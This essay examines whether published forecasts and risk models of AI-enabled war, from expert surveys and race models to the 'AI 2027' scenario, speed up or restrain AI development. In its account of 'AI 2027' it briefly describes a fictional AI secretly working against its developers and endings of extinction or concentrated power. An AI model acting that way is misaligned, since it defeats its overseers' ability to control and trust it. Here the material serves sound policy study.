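# Whether published risk models of AI-enabled conflict shape the AI development they assess

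## What the risk models are, and how a forecast can change its subject

Researchers, think tanks, AI companies and governments estimate how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to bring about a war or some other catastrophe, and how bad it would be. A risk model is any explicit method of making such an estimate, such as a survey of experts, a simulated crisis, a set of equations or a worked-out scenario. These models often assess AI-enabled conflict, meaning armed conflict or escalation that AI systems, or the competition to build them, cause, speed up or make worse. Their readers include the people who fund, train, release, deploy and restrict AI systems, and whose decisions make up AI development. A published risk model may therefore change the development it assesses. Whether this happens in practice, and in which direction, is disputed.

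A warning about Taiwan shows the problem, although it only partly concerns AI. At a hearing in 2021, a US senator asked Admiral Phil Davidson, the retiring head of US Indo-Pacific Command, whether the odds of a conflict over the island had changed. Davidson answered that the threat was manifest "in the next six years", or by 2027. This was one expert's judgement without a probability, so it barely qualifies as a risk model, but journalists have followed its effects closely. According to Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024), the date helped steer billions of dollars towards US forces in the Pacific, and a congressional aide drew a "direct line" from the testimony to new money for arming Taiwan. Domino Theory's *Is China Invading Taiwan in 2027* reports that Congress also gave the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a budget framework for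 those forces, more than the Pentagon requested in each year after the testimony, including 60% more in fiscal 2024.

Companies planned around the date too. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the autonomous-weapons maker Anduril, said on a podcast that everything the company built had to assume a Chinese move on Taiwan in 2027, though he added that this assumption might be wrong (reported in Briefly's *Palmer Luckey says Anduril has an internal 'China 27' strategy*). Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* examines the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which set out in the same years to field autonomous weapons faster. Defense News mentions Replicator only to illustrate how a deadline hurries officials, and does not attribute the programme to Davidson's warning.

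In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies concluded that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026) and have no fixed timeline for unification. *U.S. Intelligence* (Arms Control Association, 2026) contrasts this finding with the common reading of earlier official statements. The absence of a plan is consistent with three explanations. The warning may have been wrong from the start, the weapons that followed it may have made an invasion less attractive, or Washington may have confused the date by which China's army was to be ready with the date on which it would attack, an error that American officials had spent years trying to correct.

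### Three families of risk model

Most published probabilities come from asking people. For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network ran the study. Respondents estimated the probability that one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public. Spread evenly over the two decades, the experts' 5% is about 0.25% a year.

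The median participant spent nine hours on two questionnaires a month apart and wrote about 4,200 words explaining their answers. The questionnaires were not about AI, though participants with higher estimates often mentioned new military technologies, current wars and weakening arms control. The median expert also put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

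The second questionnaire covered remedies, including a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states and a "failsafe review", in which each state looks for ways that accident or error could lead to nuclear use.

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe before 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Cut in that risk from a crisis network | 25% | 15% |
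| Cut in that risk from failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% |
| Cut in that risk from all six proposed policies | 50% | 42% |
| Chance that states set up the network | 15% | 10% |
| The same, if $500 million goes into the effort | 25% | 18% |
| Chance that states carry out the reviews | 15% | 7% |
| The same, if $500 million goes into the effort | 30% | 10% |

Most of these rows are conditional forecasts of what will happen if somebody takes a named action. By the experts' estimates, adopting all six policies would lower the headline figure from 5% to about 2.5%. The 5% should already reflect the modest chance that governments will adopt them, so if the survey persuaded governments to act, that figure would be too high.

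*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a Delphi study of 272 AI experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds in late 2025. One of the 24 risks they assessed was "competitive dynamics", in which AI developers or states race for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. If organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance that this risk would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). Their estimate fell to 7% if organisations and governments take pragmatic and cost-effective measures.

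Neither number is a probability of war, because a financial loss above $100 billion or more than a million deaths counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies, and that experts may have pictured different measures because the questionnaire described them only briefly. The study does offer a forecast about AI development. The experts named race pressures and first-mover advantages among the contributors to the most severe risks. They assigned the main responsibility for most risks to general-purpose AI developers and to governments and regulators, who are also the readers best placed to react.

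Another family of risk models puts human or machine players in an invented crisis and records their moves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the players were language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The remaining family consists of mathematical models and scenarios that show where a race would lead under given assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing between racing and pausing, and finds that the choice depends heavily on how harmful each believes a loss of control over AI would be.

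The families of models use one another's results. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A reader of their model may take it for independent support of the opinions it uses as an input. Forecasting researchers present their surveys more modestly. The abstract of a later version of the nuclear study, the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, describes judgmental forecasting as a complement to formal models, scenarios and wargames, all of which have limitations.

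### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton named the central idea in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the withdrawals ruin it. The prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation" and prompts behaviour that makes it true. Afterwards the prophet cites the ruin as proof of having been right. Merton also gives the example of two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, both build up arms, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

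Merton mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The philosopher Roger Buck gave the standard illustration in 1963. An economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many growers believe the prediction and use their land for something else that the glut never comes. The forecast may still have been sound when the economist made it.

The predictions in both stories turn out plainly true or false, but an estimate of 5% does not. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) deals with this by defining the effect in terms of probability. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones needs all ten coins to win, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had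 not meant to vote turn out for Jones. Now Smith needs all ten coins. The broadcast has exactly reversed the odds without settling the result, so a definition that requires a forecast to change the outcome with certainty would exclude this case.

Kopec calls a prediction reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. The prediction is self-fulfilling if spreading it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely. The change can be any size, so the definition suits this subject, where a warning might change the chance of war by a fraction of a percentage point.

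Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, argues that definitions of this type miss the essential condition, which is that people form a belief from the content of a prediction and act on that belief. Suppose a scientist publishes an article that predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period, but overestimates the number. Editors notice the article because its author is well known, and the stories they run about it bring the total up to the predicted number. Publication made the prediction come true, but no editor believed it or even needed to understand it.

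The objection has merit in politics. A legislator who quotes an alarming forecast to pass a bill that was already proposed is using the forecast much as the editors used the article. Some members of Congress may have used Davidson's testimony this way, since lawmakers had set up the Pacific Deterrence Initiative shortly before the hearing. But Harel's own definition is hard to apply to war. It requires comparing a theory's earlier predictions with its later ones to see whether the theory began to fail or succeed once people believed it. That works for wheat prices, which economists forecast every year, but there is no comparable series of nuclear wars. Kopec's definition fits these forecasts better, provided one also asks, as Harel does, who believed what.

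*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) tests whether a belief is self-fulfilling by asking whether the behaviour and the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. If they would not, the belief merely reflected reality or served as an excuse. In one of Biggs's examples, one side in a conflict attacks because it believes the other is aggressive, and so provokes the attack it feared. The two sides cannot easily tell this from a conflict with a real aggressor. Outsiders do little better, because the clearest evidence comes from experiments, and nobody can randomly assign governments beliefs about war.

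### The effect on development and the effect on conflict

Writers on the subject often pass straight from "the warning made them build faster" to "the warning made war more likely". These are separate claims. A forecast may change development, and the changed development may then raise the chance of conflict, lower it or leave it alone. If the forecast works only through development, and development is either fast or slow, the two steps multiply:

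change in the chance of war = (chance of fast development with the forecast − chance without it) × (chance of war if development is fast − chance if it is slow)

Suppose, with invented numbers, a warning raises the chance of fast development from 50% to 60%, and the chance of war is 6% after fast development and 4% after slow development. The warning then raises the chance of war by 0.2 percentage points. If the 6% and 4% were swapped, the warning would lower the chance of war by the same amount.

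Scholars disagree about which of those last two numbers is larger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing makes war more likely because it hastens the automation of warfare and leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It also obscures the balance of power, since nobody can count AI capability as they count missiles, so two rivals may both expect to win. A state that fears a rival's sudden leap ahead may be quick to attack even if the fear is groundless. But Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to think advanced AI could favour peace. It could ease scarcity, help monitor arms control agreements and correct the misperceptions that lead to war. Some of the scholars they cite doubt that even a superintelligent system could overcome the countermeasures that protect a nuclear deterrent.

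People disagree about the Taiwan case in the same way. Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, argued in Semafor's *The startup with a plan to defend Taiwan* that large numbers of missiles and swarms of intelligent weapons would "give China pause". Domino Theory, drawing on the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, raises the concern that preparing for a war in 2027 could instead help bring it about. Both accept that the 2027 date influenced preparations.

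A forecast can also reach a rival directly, without first affecting any laboratory or arms factory, a route the formula above omits. At a summit near San Francisco in November 2023, according to an American official, Xi Jinping complained about American reports of Chinese military plans for 2027 or 2035 and said no such plans existed.

### Secret models

A forecast can change its subject without being published. Kopec counts any expression of a prediction as spreading it, and gives the example of a school that places a new pupil in a reading group for weak readers, which shows anyone who knows about the groups what the school expects. Harel's definition depends on what the people who act believe, however they came to believe it, so a classified estimate given to a president can meet it.

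In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a 30% chance of success. Williams and colleagues recount that the Chiefs described this to President Kennedy as "a fair chance", and that Kennedy reportedly took the odds to be favourable. The phrase replaced the estimate and went directly to the person making the decision, with no public involvement.

Secret models can therefore show how a forecast reaches decision-makers and how it changes on the way. They show much less about the other effects of publishing a forecast, because voters, investors and outside critics never see them, and a rival sees only the weapons or policies that follow. Davidson's warning was part public and part secret. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, later testified that it rested on a speech by Xi, and by 2024 US officials had still not released the text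 of that speech.

There are three main views of how published warnings affect AI development. The first is that they speed it up, because each side that reads about a dangerous technology concludes that it must develop it before a rival does. The second is that they restrain it, because vivid accounts of the danger make pauses, rules and agreements look better than carrying on. The third is that they change little, because rivalry, profit and budgets drive the decisions, and decision-makers cite whichever forecast supports what they have already chosen to do.

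## The view that warnings speed up AI development

Those who think that warnings speed up AI development rely on some mix of three effects. A warning may frighten a government into trying to outpace a rival, persuade investors and ministries that the technology is worth having, or make ordinary safety standards seem too burdensome.

### Fear of a rival

Two Cambridge researchers, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), made the argument early in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which assessed the risks of an actual race to build AI and of describing AI development as a race. The dangers they considered included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that talk of a race had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) went further,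 arguing that the real danger is that everyone will perceive a race and rush to deploy unsafe systems, not that any one country will fall behind.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how the perception of an AI race could become accurate. The process is the same as in Merton's example of two nations arming against each other, but with investment in AI instead of guns. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, and its best-known precedents are the American fear of a "missile gap" and Lewis Richardson's arms-race equations.

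In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, warned in a public report that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. The spending was meant to speed up American development and the export controls to slow China's, so the same warning can speed up development in one country and slow it in another.

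The race became an argument against domestic regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that if outrunning an adversary matters most, a state should minimise rules that slow its own developers. When announcing a 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

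The evidence for the Chinese half is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues quote ÓhÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of China racing America to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article supports this but is not independent evidence, because it draws on a paper that ÓhÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The article reports that China's main AI strategy never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" towards it, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. The heads of several Chinese companies want to build AGI, but their companies spend a fraction of what American firms do.

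If this account is right, the American fear fits Merton's "false definition of the situation", but some nine years of race talk have not yet made China race for AGI. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may still feel compelled to join if the story takes hold. A complaint at a 2025 conference in Shanghai is one small sign of how that could happen. A Chinese participant said that the White House's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

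### The warning as an advertisement

A forecast that AI could decide a war implies that AI will be both very powerful and dangerous. Readers can act on the first claim and ignore the second. For example, a defence ministry might decide that a lead in AI is worth paying for, and investors might then fund AI companies because they expect the ministry to become a customer.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, describes how forecasts of AGI can affect its development. Optimistic forecasts bring in money and talent and signal urgency to regulators, which may accelerate development. Pessimistic ones may reduce investment or breed complacency, which may slow it. The study's example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals.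 Gordon Moore, who first made the observation, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because everyone in the industry recognised that "if you don't stay on essentially that curve they will fall behind". By 1994 the American chip industry was using the curve as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and firms, investors and governments could plan around the same dates.

Moore's explanation also depends on fear of rivals. But chipmakers could check regularly whether they were keeping up with the predicted curve, and nobody can check in the same way whether AI is on course to decide a war. Moore's Law did not warn of any danger either, so it is not evidence of which half of a warning readers respond to. Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how much more slowly chips would have improved without the prediction.

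Arbel and Tokson give a closer example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, and said little about how it worked. But the release made clear that the approach could work. Competitors redirected their efforts, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. The case shows that rivals can gain a good deal just from learning that a goal is within reach. A credible forecast gives them the same kind of information, though it is far less convincing than a working product.

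Some warnings were made to win funding. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and argued for billions of dollars in public funding so that OpenAI could keep up, according to New Yorker reporting recounted by Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", so readers can discount a warning from someone who stands to gain by it. Altman made this claim privately, not in a published model.

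### Lowered standards

Warnings may also change how carefully people build AI. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that companies and AI safety organisations have used the supposed race with China and speculative claims about human extinction to set aside the risk limits that engineers inherited from the nuclear age.

Khlaaf and Myers West's model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial nuclear power. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, Starr (1981) proposed an upper bound and a design target for risk. The upper bound was an annual risk of death of 10⁻⁴ per person, or 100 deaths a year among a million people, which Starr considered equivalent to the routine risks people normally accept. The design target was 10⁻⁸, or one death a year among 100 million people,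 about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards. (The passage they quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million, which should be 0.01.) Engineers can only estimate a plant's risk by analysing its design, and they may be badly wrong. If they aim for the target, the true risk can be up to 10,000 times their estimate without exceeding the upper bound.

Starr also held that in a democracy specialists should only measure risk, leaving society to decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both. Under the strictest standard safety level that engineers use, a protective system may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 times it is needed. In their frameworks, the companies instead promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or defining the phrase. Khlaaf and Myers West see a self-fulfilling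 prophecy in which the Pentagon relaxes its standards to avoid falling behind China, the armed forces adopt unreliable systems that an enemy can exploit, and the United States ends up at the disadvantage it feared.

Much of their evidence that the race argument caused the change consists of public statements, which officials may have made only to justify decisions they had already taken. A more direct example is US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's order to integrate AI into various military systems. Arbel and Tokson quote his reasoning that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want, so Hegseth was openly accepting less safety for more speed on the ground that a race is under way.

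Extinction warnings fit the argument less well. A warning that AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone puts each person's annual risk at 100 times Starr's upper bound, so by Starr's standard it is a reason to forbid the technology. Khlaaf and Myers West can reply that such warnings draw attention away from failures that engineers can measure, such as a system that misidentifies targets. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because Starr's criteria were for civilian power stations and came decades after the first bombs. They show that a country in an arms race can hold civilian technology to strict standards, but they reveal little about how carefully it built its weapons.

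### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the pressure to cut corners on safety in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

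Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 each have an even chance of winning if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cut safety from 100% to 99% would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but it would also add a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so both teams keep complete safety and there is no disaster.

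If each team in the model learns its own capability, its safety level in equilibrium is half that capability. A weak team takes more risk because it would rarely win otherwise, while a strong team has more to lose. The more capable team always wins, but sometimes both teams are weak and the winner's safety level is low, so the overall risk of disaster is 33%.

If everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader can calculate how much safety its lead allows. It takes precautions only up to the point where a rival with no precautions would draw level. A lead of 0.2 therefore results in 20% safety and an 80% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more results in complete safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

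The formulas give these risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams, enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is usually worse than private knowledge, but the order reverses in the third row, where enmity is moderate and shortcuts matter more than skill (a low μ). The first row is a reason for caution about publishing capability forecasts, since two bitter rivals who learn from a forecast how close they are could both become less careful. The last row suggests that drawing more teams into the race may matter more. If three more teams join because a forecast convinces them that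 the prize is worth having, the risk rises from 0% to 60% even when nobody knows who is ahead.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That has changed, and Arbel and Tokson describe companies that now trade places on public leaderboards every month.

In the model, what teams learn about capabilities is exact and true, whereas a forecast is rough and may be wrong. No team can drop out or agree to common rules. Every team also knows exactly how much risk its choices carry, so it can learn nothing from a warning about accidents. The model therefore omits the main way a warning might restrain development. It can represent warnings about a rival, which would raise e. Vice President JD Vance gave such a warning when he suggested that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved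 to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Armstrong and colleagues also see a drawback in secrecy, which can prevent the trust that agreements between teams require.

### Two documents and their effects

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness", a long essay projecting AI trends over the coming decade. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and that the United States should spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy to beat China. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

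The essay may not have caused the recommendation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that the essay "has reportedly been influential in US policy circles", but mentions the commission separately and draws no connection between them. The two publications share a theme and appeared five months apart, but this is weak evidence of influence, particularly as Altman had been using the Manhattan Project comparison with officials seven years earlier.

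The essay's financial effects are better documented. Shortly after publishing it, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name. Transformer reports that the fund manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. So the forecast did move money towards AI infrastructure. How much extra building resulted is unclear, because buying existing shares helps a company only indirectly, for instance by making it easier to raise capital.

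In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the head of the AI company Scale AI, published "Superintelligence Strategy", which aimed to prevent a race. They argued that if a state bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project by cyberattack or, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They called this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" and opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI because it would provoke such a response. Less than two months earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

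If states believe the forecast of sabotage, they may abandon attempts at dominance, leaving nothing to sabotage. The forecast would then not come true, as its authors would wish. But a government may conclude that great powers now expect sabotage from one another, and prepare its own. The rival then hides or fortifies its own data centres, which looks like preparation for a sudden leap.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, disagree about when such fears lead to war. Like Rendall and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that even a groundless fear of a rival's breakthrough could provoke an attack. One possible remedy he offers is to hide AGI facilities so that attacks look unlikely to succeed. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, sees the danger in a long period when nobody knows which capabilities each side has, and suggests that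 a faster and more transparent race might be more stable.

Kreps's view can be reconciled with the race model, in which knowledge of rivals is harmful, because the two concern different disasters. The disaster in the model is an accident caused by skimped precautions, while Kreps worries about a war caused by miscalculation. Publishing capability forecasts could make an accident more likely and a war less likely. None of these writers cites a case of one state sabotaging another's AI project, so the claim that "Superintelligence Strategy" encourages sabotage remains a prediction about how leaders will reason.

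### Whether the incentives form a race

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) objects to inferring incentives from behaviour. If chess champions play chess furiously at an event that gives prizes only for checkers, they have chosen a bad strategy, and the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters. Likewise, the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that doing so is in their interest. Grace pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can. The cities do not know whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city gains nothing by winning if they contain soldiers.

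This is a good argument against racing, but it does not refute the claim that warnings speed up AI development, and may even strengthen it. If racing does not benefit the racers, mistaken beliefs must explain some of it, and forecasts are one source of such beliefs. Grace does undermine the assumption, often made in discussions of an AI race, that rivals will never stop and that talking to them is pointless. The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI depend on that assumption being false. A defender of racing could answer that incentives change as rivals act, and that once one country has fielded effective AI weapons, its neighbour has good reason to be afraid, whatever started the race.

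A more damaging objection is that companies and governments would have raced without any warnings. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, with money and physics as the only constraints. An analysis quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that the actual AGI race is among companies, most of them American. If so, warnings about China would not be driving it. As early as 2018, when the company now called Meta was facing regulation over a privacy scandal, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) traces the cold-war framing largely to states and policy commentators who already regarded AI as vital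 to national security. On that reading, governments' fears are at least as much a cause of the alarming forecasts as a result of them.

Those who blame warnings have two replies. The first is that the profits driving AI companies lie mostly in the future, so investors need a forecast to pursue them. This is true, but they need a forecast of capability and revenue, which doesn't require a model of war. The second is that a warning can do harm even if it didn't start the race, if it leads to the removal of a rule or test that would otherwise have survived. The evidence supports this reply better, though it also shows how much the effect depends on politics. The Biden administration feared China and required AI companies to report on safety, while the Trump administration cited the race with China as its reason to deregulate.

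Separating the effect of warnings from that of rivalry would require a decision that officials made because of a published forecast and would not have made for profit or ordinary military competition. Profit alone cannot explain Hegseth's order, since the Pentagon does not sell AI, but military competition could. In the quoted remarks, Hegseth refers to a race without citing any forecast.

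## The view that warnings restrain AI development

Many people who publish alarming forecasts about AI hope the forecasts will be self-defeating. They hope readers will see where a race is heading and slow down or strike a deal, so that the disaster never comes, even though the forecast will then look wrong in hindsight. In the Bible, Jonah's prophecy that Nineveh would be destroyed proved false in this way, because the people heeded his warning and mended their ways, and God spared the city.

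This argument is stronger for war than for most predictions. Roger Buck's wheat growers switched crops for profit, not to prevent a glut. Hardly anyone wants a nuclear war or an AI beyond human control, so a reader who believes a warning of either has a strong motive to prevent the outcome. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a forecast that makes a loss of control look worse could lead a state to pause instead of race.

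### From warning to restraint

A warning can prevent a conflict only if its readers believe it, have some control over the danger, know what to do about it and expect others to do their part. Readers may dismiss it as science fiction or, like the official who heard Sam Altman's, as a sales pitch. Those who believe it may have too little power, since a citizen cannot make a laboratory pause and even a laboratory can pause only its own work. Officials who have the power may not know which measure would help. A government that does know may still hold back because it expects its rival to carry on. If, hypothetically, each step had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, a warning would succeed only 24% of the time.

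Whether a warning restrains AI development or speeds it up also depends on what a government expects its rival to do. A government that fully believes a forecast has good reason to stop if it expects its rival to stop, but may conclude that it must build faster if it expects the rival to continue. A warning is therefore more likely to restrain its readers if it comes with an agreement whose compliance each side can verify.

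### The year-2000 computer fault

The best-known warning that may have worked concerned computer dates. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. During the 1990s engineers warned that payrolls, banks and power stations might fail, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived, and many people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated. This is the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation prevents the failures that would have shown it was needed.

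People still dispute how much the repairs mattered. Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States and Britain and fared about as well. Defenders answer that some of these countries relied less on computers, and that all of them used imported software that its makers had already repaired for bigger customers. Defenders can also point to faults that were missed, such as one in a program at a Sheffield hospital laboratory. From January 2000 it miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Both sides may be partly right. Repairs to critical systems probably prevented serious failures, but some of the money went on equipment that would have kept working anyway or that staff could have fixed after it failed.

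The engineers' warning was easy to act on. Doubters could inspect the faulty code, the machines' owners knew how to repair it, and a bank gained by repairing its own systems whatever its competitors did. A state considering whether to give up a lead in AI faces a much harder choice. Forecasts of nuclear winter and of the spread of nuclear weapons are closer parallels, because they required a response from rival states.

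Any forecaster whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the outcome. That claim should be believed only if someone can identify the action that prevented it, as the programmers in this case can point to the code they rewrote.

### "AI 2027"

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the coming years of AI development in steps as short as a month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that millions of people have read it.

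In the scenario, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China's leader commits the country to the AI race, begins to nationalise AI research and gathers computing power beside a nuclear power station. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model. The American president responds with cyberattacks, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. By August the White House has asked the Pentagon for a plan to physically attack Chinese data centres, and hawks in Beijing are urging action against Taiwan. China fears losing and would like an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats produce no agreement.

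The plot includes a warning that fails. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them and ask the company to shelve it. The managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese project is only two months behind. The story then splits into two endings, one where the race continues and one where the company slows down. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the first as human extinction and the second as an irreversible concentration of power.

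*AI 2027* presents its scenario as a best guess, not a recommendation. A footnote denies any attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy and adds, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" The paper aims to start a broad conversation about how to steer towards something better. In Jasmine Sun's interview *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), co-author Kokotajlo compared silence to riding in a bus heading for a cliff and telling nobody, for fear that the driver might accelerate. He thought the best hope was to get the driver to brake.

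Kokotajlo also admitted he was seriously worried that AI companies would use the scenario to raise money and would cite it, along with China, as a reason to cut corners on safety. He defended publishing it by arguing that the companies would do what they wanted anyway and would find another justification if "AI 2027" did not exist. But if the companies are that hard to influence, the scenario cannot restrain them directly either. Kokotajlo's hope makes sense only if other readers, such as voters and officials, are easier to persuade and can force the companies to slow down.

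People can also find remedies by working through a scenario. In one of the team's war games, players had advanced AI systems design reliable lie detectors. Each country could then question the other's leaders every day about whether any of their people were breaking a treaty, which made the treaty far more credible. The lie detectors also exposed disloyal officials and set off a coup and a countercoup.

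### Being read and being acted on

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader in government. In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat published a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, and six days later one with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate between a pseudonymous critic and a defender of the scenario, reproduces the relevant exchange. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He made his remark about Americans enslaved to Chinese AI in the same answer.

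SE Gyges concludes that if the authors wanted people like Vance to take a pause seriously, they failed completely, because the thriller about China overshadowed the message about safety. A commenter calls this uncharitable, arguing that American officials have viewed new technology through competition with China for more than a decade, so getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause at once is a very good result for a single piece of writing.

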